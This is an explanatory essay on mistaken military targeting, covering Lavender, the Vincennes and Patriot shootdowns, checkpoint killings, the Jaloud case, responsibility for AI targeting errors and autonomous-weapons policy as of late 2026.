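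Whoever approved the target at Minab had to know what the building was, but nobody had to judge hostile intent from the behaviour of anyone inside it. The case therefore offers little evidence about how software would judge a driver, though it shows how easily a label can go out of date.

### Lavender and the lists of suspected militants

The Israeli army's Lavender system raised a similar problem with people instead of buildings. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They said the software learned the characteristics of known militants and then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They said it had marked about 37,000 people at its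 peak.

According to these officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people early in the war and found that about 90 per cent were members. The army then allowed units to use the lists without examining the raw intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

A 10 per cent error rate applied to 37,000 people means 3,700 who did not belong to either group, although a checkpoint gunner whose alarms were right nine times in ten would be doing extraordinarily well. The officers said the software had wrongly picked out police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name, and people who had acquired a militant's old phone. Checking that the target was a man would catch hardly any of these errors.

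The 90 per cent figure is also open to doubt. It implies more than 33,000 correct names, which is about as many fighters as Israel thought Hamas had when the war began. Either the software found nearly all of them, or the staff who checked the sample counted people with looser ties as members. They presumably relied on much the same intelligence as the software, so they could have made the same mistakes.

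The army rejected the account, saying that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must examine each target independently. However, The Guardian later reported a 2023 talk in which an officer from Israel's signals intelligence unit described using machine learning to find unknown Hamas members based on known ones. The talk supports the officers' account of what the technology could do, but does not establish how carefully people checked the names.

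The error rate measures only part of the harm. Abraham's sources said that the army often bombed marked men at home and accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant. As an invented example, suppose 100 such strikes each killed the marked man and five bystanders. At a 10 per cent error rate, ten of the 510 civilians killed would be men the software had marked by mistake. Commanders' decisions about where to strike, and how many bystander deaths to accept, would account for nearly all the others.

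Lavender, too, was judging status, and a man's rating did not depend on whether he was attacking anyone when the bomb fell.

### An airliner and two friendly jets

Automated air defence has a longer record. It also resembles the gunner's problem more closely, because crews must decide within minutes or seconds whether an approaching craft is hostile. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The airliner had just taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military jets also used.

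US Navy investigators compared the crew's reports with recorded data from the ship's Aegis combat system. The data showed the airliner climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. Some of the crew reported that it was descending towards them, and one operator had read a military code that probably came from a different aircraft that was still on the ground. The investigators suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to unconsciously distort the data. Aegis displayed the correct information, but the crew had to decide what the aircraft was.

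The crew also used warnings as a test of intent. They called the airliner seven times on a military emergency frequency it could not receive, and three times on a civilian one. Its pilots had little reason to think the civilian calls were for them. The ship's captain had less than four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and he had received no reply.

The opposite happened in the two Patriot failures of 2003. In the first, on 23 March, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both airmen. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, apparently aimed at the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. The second was the shooting down of the US Navy jet in April, described earlier.

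A British board of inquiry found several causes:

- The Patriot's criteria for such missiles were very broad, because they covered types from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq was likely to have.
- The Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed.
- The battery's own communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked the wider picture of what was flying.
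- The crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats, with little on spotting false alarms.

The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed if the crew had waited. Treating any fast object on a collision course as an attack works for missiles, but the Tornado was an aircraft flying home.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed the Patriot's performance. Patriots had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, apparently successfully, and shot down two friendly jets, so nearly a fifth of their 11 targets were friendly. The panel pointed out that coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units, which gave the system possibly millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft. With so many harmless aircraft, as with harmless cars at a checkpoint, even a tiny error rate would lead to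 a few deaths.

The Vincennes crew would have spared the airliner if they had trusted their system's data more, whereas the Patriot crew would have spared the Tornado by doubting their system's label. Neither crew had a good way to tell whether to trust their system more or less. The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more involvement and control, but this would help only if they also had the time and information to use it. The Vincennes crew misidentified the airliner even with a fully manned command centre.

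### What would show that AI lowers civilian deaths

Larry Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether anyone checks the result afterwards, whichever of a human or a machine made the decision. A military that wanted to show that AI targeting saves civilians would need to publish at least:

- which strikes used AI, and whether it found the target, identified it or checked it for civilians;
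- how many civilians died or were injured in strikes with and without it, counted in the same way and with reports from outside the military;
- the rules and type of target in each case, so that a change in the rules could not pass for an effect of the software;
- how many proposed targets people or software rejected, and why.

It would also need to report civilian deaths both in total and per strike. If AI halved the civilian deaths in each strike but allowed three times as many strikes, the total would rise by half, even though supporters could truthfully call the software more precise.

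The best evidence would come from a randomised trial like the one suggested earlier for lasers, with every unit following the same rules. Suppose civilians are harmed in 20 per cent of strikes and a tool cuts this to 15 per cent. Researchers would need about 900 strikes with the tool and 900 without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The 217 strikes in the Somalia data are far too few. The 13,000 targets in Iran would have been plenty if the US had kept a comparison group and looked properly for civilian casualties.

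No military appears to have published such a comparison. The Pentagon officials Harper quotes praised Maven's speed and scale but gave no figures on civilian harm. The US does publish some casualty counts. In its congressionally required report covering 2025, it accepted that two attacks in Yemen had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). But the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, so nobody outside the military can sort counts like these by whether AI was used.

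The Pentagon could test the revised version of Maven without any new strikes by running it on the target list as it stood on 27 February 2026, using only the intelligence available that day, and counting the civilian sites it flagged. Staff would also have to check a random sample of the targets it passed to learn what it missed. The test would show whether the changes would have caught the school in Minab, and how many other harmless buildings were on the list. It would be much less useful for vehicles like the van at Barisha, because no database records why a man is driving home at night.

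## Who answers for a mistaken judgement

A soldier who shoots a harmless driver has usually made a mistake of fact, believing that the driver was attacking. Whether the mistake excuses him depends on the kind of belief the law requires.

English courts judge a person who used force in self-defence on the facts as he honestly believed them to be, even if he had poor reasons for believing them. To claim self-defence for a killing under US military law, a soldier must have believed that the force was necessary and must also have had reasonable grounds to fear death or serious injury. A gunner who fired because of a rumour his colleagues had all dismissed could therefore have a defence in England but not before a US court-martial.

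The two tests often lead to the same result, because jurors tend to doubt that anyone sincerely held a very unreasonable belief. The European Court of Human Rights considered the English test in 2016, in the case of Jean Charles de Menezes, whom London police mistook for a suicide bomber and shot dead on an underground train in July 2005. The court accepted the test and treated reasonableness mainly as evidence of whether the officers' belief was genuine.

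Under both tests, courts consider what the soldier knew at the time. Lawyers often trace this rule to the trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose troops devastated northern Norway because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on the charge over this destruction because he had honestly judged it necessary.

### The presumption of civilian status

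The laws of war also require an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, under Article 50 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. When Britain joined the treaty, it declared that this rule applies only if substantial doubt remains after commanders have assessed the available information, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops.

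The US never ratified the protocol, and for years the Pentagon denied in its law-of-war manual that customary law contained such a presumption. It reversed itself in July 2023. The revised manual requires commanders to presume that a person is protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates otherwise. That still appears to be the US position.

The manual gives no percentage, but a driver with a 1 per cent chance of being a bomber would be protected under almost any reading of it. The presumption has had little effect at checkpoints because soldiers there usually claim self-defence, which can justify force against a civilian. If De Cock is right that a shot in self-defence during a war is still legally an attack, the presumption should apply to those shots too.

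### How every soldier can be cleared

After 95 convoy and checkpoint shootings in Afghanistan, McChrystal knew of no case in which the person shot had proved to be a threat. An army with that record knows that the next alarm is very probably false, but the gunner who raises it may not, and the legal tests depend on what he knew. If commanders never pass on the record, each new gunner can reasonably believe that a fast car is a bomb.

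The reasonableness test also compares a soldier with others who had the same training. If that training makes most gunners fire too early, firing too early will look reasonable.

The same faults recur in the US Army files that the ACLU summarised. Investigators found that four fatal shootings between February and April 2005 were all within the rules of engagement (ROE), and each time advised commanders to "continue to reinforce ROE training". In the first, troops had killed three men in a car with an empty coffin on its roof. The investigator noted that the unit had already begun to standardise its checkpoint signs. Two weeks after that shooting, Lozano fired at the Corolla from a roadblock that had no signs.

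In March 2006 a sniper team watched someone crouch on a highway median after curfew for about 45 seconds, then killed him. He was a boy of 12 or 13, and there was no bomb. A superior wrote that the sniper "acted within my expectations". That may well have been true, but nobody in the summary appears to have asked whether those expectations were sound.

A court can sometimes hold an organisation responsible even when prosecutors charge no individual. No police officer faced trial for killing de Menezes, but in 2007 a jury convicted the London force under health and safety law for the way it had run the operation, and the judge fined it £175,000. In a similar case against an army, a court could examine the missing signs and the ignored statistics without prosecutors having to prove that any gunner was careless. Iraqi families have no comparable option in US courts.

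### Investigations, discipline and payments

The US Army usually examined these shootings through an administrative inquiry, known as a 15-6 after the regulation that governs it. A commander appoints an officer, often from the same larger unit, to collect statements and recommend what to do. The commander can accept or reject the findings. The inquiry can't convict anyone, but the commander may refer the case to criminal investigators.

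In most of these cases, the investigator heard only from soldiers. One exception was a case from January 2006, in which US personnel scouting a house in Baghdad killed a couple who lived there. The personnel said that the man had opened fire with a rifle, and the couple's son said that his mother had been shouting "thieves, thieves". The investigator found that the troops had acted in self-defence, but also that the couple had believed they were being robbed. So each side had probably taken the other for attackers, which the soldiers' statements alone might never have revealed.

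Some findings are hard to reconcile with the evidence in the same file. In one case, soldiers burning rubbish shot at an accelerating car. The typed report cleared them, but a handwritten note on the same page read, "Proper escalation of force not used."

US soldiers in Iraq were rarely disciplined for shooting civilians by mistake. In July 2005 Brigadier General Don Alston, spokesman for the coalition, said he knew of no soldier disciplined for shooting a civilian at a checkpoint or in traffic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shots to the Heart of Iraq*. The military said it investigated every fatal shooting by its troops, but it seldom published the findings. Baghdad police had received reports of 33 unarmed civilians killed by US forces in the city in about the previous ten weeks. One was Salah Jmor, a Swiss academic from a prominent Kurdish family. A soldier in a passing convoy shot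 him through the windscreen of his brother's car. The brother said that he had seen no signal and that no US investigator had contacted the family.

Alston may not have known of every case, and an army shouldn't punish a gunner for a mistake that any careful person could have made. But investigators cleared soldiers in more than three quarters of the reports Gregory read. Where investigators never questioned the other witnesses, it is hard to know how many of the soldiers they cleared had been careful.

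Under US law, foreigners can claim compensation for some harm that American forces cause, but not for harm in combat. Commanders in Iraq could instead make condolence payments, normally up to $2,500 for a death, to express sympathy without admitting fault. The investigator who cleared the troops who shot the nearly blind Audi driver thought the driver's widow should receive one. After soldiers in Kirkuk killed a driver and a bystander and wounded another bystander, an investigator recommended payments only for the two bystanders. The file on Ali Salem Gaber, who died in his parked truck, suggests someone received 10,000 dinars, about $7, for damage to the vehicle.

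Such payments can reach a family quickly because nobody has to prove negligence. However, the army that fired also decides who deserves the money, so a family may get nothing if the investigator still believes the driver was a threat.

### Jaloud v. the Netherlands

One checkpoint death in Iraq did reach an international court. At about 2.12 am on 21 April 2004, someone in a passing car fired at a checkpoint in southern Iraq. The Iraqi guards fired back and the car drove off. A Dutch patrol arrived to investigate, and its commander, whom the judges called Lieutenant A., walked up the road to look for spent cartridges.

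At about 2.45 a Mercedes hit barrels that were part of the checkpoint and kept going. The lieutenant heard shots, believed they came from the car and dived for cover. As the car passed, he fired 28 rounds at its rear in about seven seconds. Azhar Sabah Jaloud, a 29-year-old passenger, died within the hour.

The driver said he had drunk two cans of beer and had not noticed the unlit checkpoint until it was too late. A guard recalled loud voices from the car radio. The interpreter had shouted "stop" in Arabic and thought a warning shot would have worked. A Dutch sergeant shouted to the others to stop firing, but the shooting continued.

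Dutch prosecutors closed the case that summer. They presumed that an Iraqi bullet had killed Jaloud and held that the lieutenant could claim self-defence anyway. When Jaloud's father asked a Dutch appeal court to order a prosecution, his lawyers relied on Article 50. The public prosecutor replied that the Dutch were on a peacekeeping mission with its own rules of engagement, which sometimes allowed force against civilians.

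The appeal court refused in 2008. It accepted that the lieutenant had probably mistaken friendly fire for fire from the car, but held that he could reasonably have believed he was under attack. Others at the scene had seen it differently, but the judges gave this little weight because the lieutenant had been standing elsewhere and one of the others had night-vision equipment. His mistake is easy to understand, because there had been a real attack from a car half an hour earlier.

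The father then went to the European Court of Human Rights. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Jaloud v. the Netherlands* (2014), the Dutch government argued that authority in the area lay with Britain and the US. The judges held that the Netherlands had kept full command of its troops and had exercised control over people passing through the checkpoint, so its human rights obligations applied there. The excerpts collected by Khairullin, in *ECHR, Jaloud v. The Netherlands*, set out four failings in the inquiry:

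- The Dutch court and the family never received the Iraqi guards' statements, or the list of which guards had fired and how often.
- Nobody kept the lieutenant apart from other witnesses in the more than six hours before investigators questioned him.
- No qualified Dutch official attended the autopsy, and the report was very short and had no pictures.
- Somebody lost the bullet fragments from the body.

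The missing statements mattered because the official record had dismissed the guards as having nothing relevant to add. In fact, none of them admitted firing at the Mercedes, which made it less certain whose shots the lieutenant had heard. But holes from two sizes of bullet suggested that he was not the only one who fired.

The court ruled unanimously that the Netherlands had violated its duty to investigate, and awarded the father damages. It did not decide whether the killing itself was unlawful. It criticised the appeal court for considering only the lieutenant's mistaken belief. Even if his mistake about the car was excusable, he could still have fired for too long. His instructions required him to fire no more shots than necessary and to stop as soon as he could, and the appeal court had made no finding on either point.

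Seven of the 17 judges agreed with the result but thought the court had been too demanding. They pointed out that the witnesses were also guarding the checkpoint, so separating them could have been dangerous. The Dutch government said that Iraqi officials had excluded its personnel from the autopsy and that the personnel feared being taken hostage. These are fair objections to two of the four findings, but they don't explain the withheld statements or the lost fragments.

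The judgment binds only European states that accept the court's authority, so a family whose relative died at an American checkpoint could not have brought the same case.

### An indictment in October 2026

On 23 October 2026 Israeli civilian prosecutors charged a reservist who worked as a local security coordinator with aggravated assault and obstruction of justice. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF soldier indicted for shooting at car in West Bank, wounding 18-year-old* reports that he had driven with a career soldier into the Palestinian village of Aqraba, outside his assigned area. He called on a passing driver to stop. Prosecutors allege the driver sped up because he realised the men were not soldiers, saw that one was masked, and feared violence. They say the coordinator then fired at least three shots at the car. A bullet lodged near the heart of the driver's 18-year-old passenger, who survived.

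The defendant says that the car had no number plates and that its driver tried to ram him and the other man, who had to jump aside. He says he then fired into the air. No court has yet decided which account is true.

The prosecutors also allege that the defendant had ignored several warnings to stay in his area, returned to collect the cartridge cases, and denied having been there. If they are right, this was not simply a reasonable misreading of a driver. Such allegations make a case easier to bring, because prosecutors do not have to rely only on what he thought the car was doing. Lieutenant A., by contrast, had reported his own shooting at once. The Israeli army's criminal investigations into the Gaza shootings may show whether prosecutors will also charge soldiers when the main dispute is whether they felt threatened.

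### Sparrow's responsibility gap

If software misjudges a driver, there may be no gunner whose belief a court can examine. Robert Sparrow built his best-known argument on that problem in *Killer Robots* (2007). He held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly answer for each wrongful death, and considered who that could be when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person:

- The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could make mistakes, and they could not predict every choice it would make after learning from experience.
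- The commander who sent it out did not choose the target and could not control the choice.
- The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it in any meaningful sense.

Since it would be unfair to blame any of them, Sparrow concluded, armies should not use such weapons.

Critics reply that the commander can answer for the decision to use the weapon, even if he did not choose its victim. An officer who put an untested program in charge of a gun on a public road would be reckless whatever the program did next. Sparrow anticipated part of this reply. He noted that officers already take responsibility for weapons that may miss, but thought that holding them responsible became less fair as the weapon made more of the decision.

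The hardest case is when a careful officer uses a well-tested program and it still kills a father on his way home. There may then be nobody to blame, but that was already possible at checkpoints before the software, when a careful gunner made a reasonable mistake. An inquiry into a soldier can look for carelessness in the last few seconds, whereas an inquiry into software has to look for it in the earlier months of design, testing and approval, among people who can't plead that they had only three seconds to decide.

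A state can also answer for a mistaken judgement, because international law makes it responsible for what its armed forces do. A court or treaty could require it to pay compensation without finding anyone personally at fault. Lawmakers could also make manufacturers liable for defects, as they do with cars.

Existing law gives victims much less. Families of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the US government and companies that helped build the Aegis system. In 1992 a US appeals court dismissed the case because the deaths arose from combat. In 1996 the US agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians on board, without admitting legal liability. The replies to Sparrow therefore show that somebody could fairly be made to answer for a machine's mistakes, but they don't show that anybody will be.

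Keeping a person in the process may only shift the blame to the wrong person. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A soldier with a few seconds to confirm an alert could be blamed for a judgement he had no means of checking. At Barisha, people made every decision after the software detected a vehicle, yet the military does not seem to have held anyone responsible.

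### What a machine's log could add

An inquiry into a shooting by software could have evidence that nobody had for the Baghdad roadblock. A good log would record:

- what the cameras and other sensors picked up, with times, including the car's speed;
- which warnings the system gave and how far away the car was;
- the score it gave the car, and the threshold for firing or alerting a soldier;
- what the soldier saw on the screen, and what he did.

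Such a log could have settled whether Calipari's car was doing 25 miles an hour or 50. In the Jaloud case, microphones might have shown where the first shots came from and how long the lieutenant kept firing after the danger had passed. A log could also help a soldier by confirming an honest account that investigators might otherwise doubt.

It would not explain why the software gave the car that score. A modern classifier combines millions or billions of numbers, and few of them have a meaning that a person could state in court. A language model can give reasons in words, but those reasons may not describe how it reached its answer.

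If the army had kept an exact copy of the program, investigators could run the recording again without the roof rack, or with a woman at the wheel, and see whether the score fell. They couldn't rerun a gunner's judgement this way. A large change in the score without the roof rack would show that the rack had mattered, but not whether it was a sensible reason for suspicion. No log would show what the driver had noticed or intended.

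Armies would also have to hand over the logs. The Dutch authorities had the guards' statements for years before any judge saw them, and a military could classify its software just as easily. An independent body would need to receive a copy of the logs automatically, before anyone knew whether the shooting was a mistake.

### Setting the number of deaths in advance

Software that fires, or advises firing, needs a threshold, so someone must decide how many harmless people it may kill for each attacker it stops, even if only by keeping the manufacturer's setting. An officer who set the threshold at a 1 in 11 chance that a driver is an attacker, for example, would accept up to ten harmless drivers killed for each attacker stopped.

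Soldiers never had to state such a number. The rule on their cards was to fire on hostile intent, and each gunner applied his own threshold, which he probably could not have put into words. Commanders have set numbers for expected bystander deaths. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike expected to kill more than 30 civilians needed the defence secretary's approval. But that number applied to people near a real target, not to people the military had mistaken for one.

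Even a low error rate would produce a shocking number of mistaken shootings. If 200 checkpoints each saw 1,000 cars a day, they would see 73 million a year between them. Software that wrongly fired on 1 harmless car in 10,000 would fire on about 7,300 a year. The leaked Iraq logs recorded 681 civilian deaths at checkpoints and around convoys in six years. To keep mistaken shootings to 100 cars a year, the software could fire on no more than 1 harmless car in 730,000. To be reasonably confident that it met that standard, testers would need to run it on about 2.2 million harmless cars without one false alarm.

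An officer might refuse to sign for any threshold, and lawyers might object that a low one would mean firing at people who were probably civilians. Both reactions would be useful. A parliament or a court can challenge a written threshold before anyone dies, whereas a gunner's threshold can be seen only after years of shootings, and only if someone has counted them. But an army might keep its threshold secret, or choose one that looks strict and never check how many people the software kills.

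### The rules at the end of 2026

US policy on autonomous weapons still appears to rest on Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last rewrote in January 2023. The directive does not ban these weapons, but it requires designers to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most new systems also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive exempts from this approval some supervised systems that defend staffed bases against incoming objects. A lawyer might argue that the exemption covers a gun aimed at approaching cars, although the drafters were probably thinking of missiles.

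In October 2026 Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

The Pentagon has meanwhile cut the staff best placed to learn from mistakes. In 2022 it launched a programme to reduce civilian harm, and the following year it opened a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that by the end of 2025 the centre had gone from 40 staff to nine. It had also scrapped a database of civilian harm and begun developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. Officials told Turse that the remaining staff could not investigate major incidents such as the school strike in Minab.

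In its 2012 guidance, which the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic praised, the Army itself had recommended keeping a database to spot trends and holding inquiries that did not simply defer to what troops had decided in the field.

Senior officers had opposed the cuts. In early 2025 Hegseth gave them three options, and nine commanders chose the mildest, which would still have cut 65 per cent of the staff. Two others asked to keep the whole programme, according to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026). Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, warned in a memo of "an increased risk of target misidentification". By August 2026 the Pentagon was considering a partial restoration.

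Lawmakers have warned that the cuts may break the law (Rose, *Hegseth "defunded, impeded" efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say*, 2026). In September the US sent no delegation to a meeting on civilian protection at NATO headquarters, part of an effort it had helped to found (Allam and Rose, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*, 2026). The Pentagon's overall count of 153 civilians killed in 2025 leaves out its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026).

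International rules on autonomous weapons are at least two years away. The Geneva talks in November 2026 produced an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, rather than a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Keaten, 2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. Decisions needed consensus, and Russia blocked formal negotiations all week. The US proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines (The Next Web, 2026, *UN talks fail to agree rules for ‘killer robots’*).

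Until then, states have the non-binding principles they endorsed in 2019. One is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. That principle leaves each army to decide whether the responsible human is the officer who set the threshold, the commander who placed the system on the road or the soldier watching the screen.
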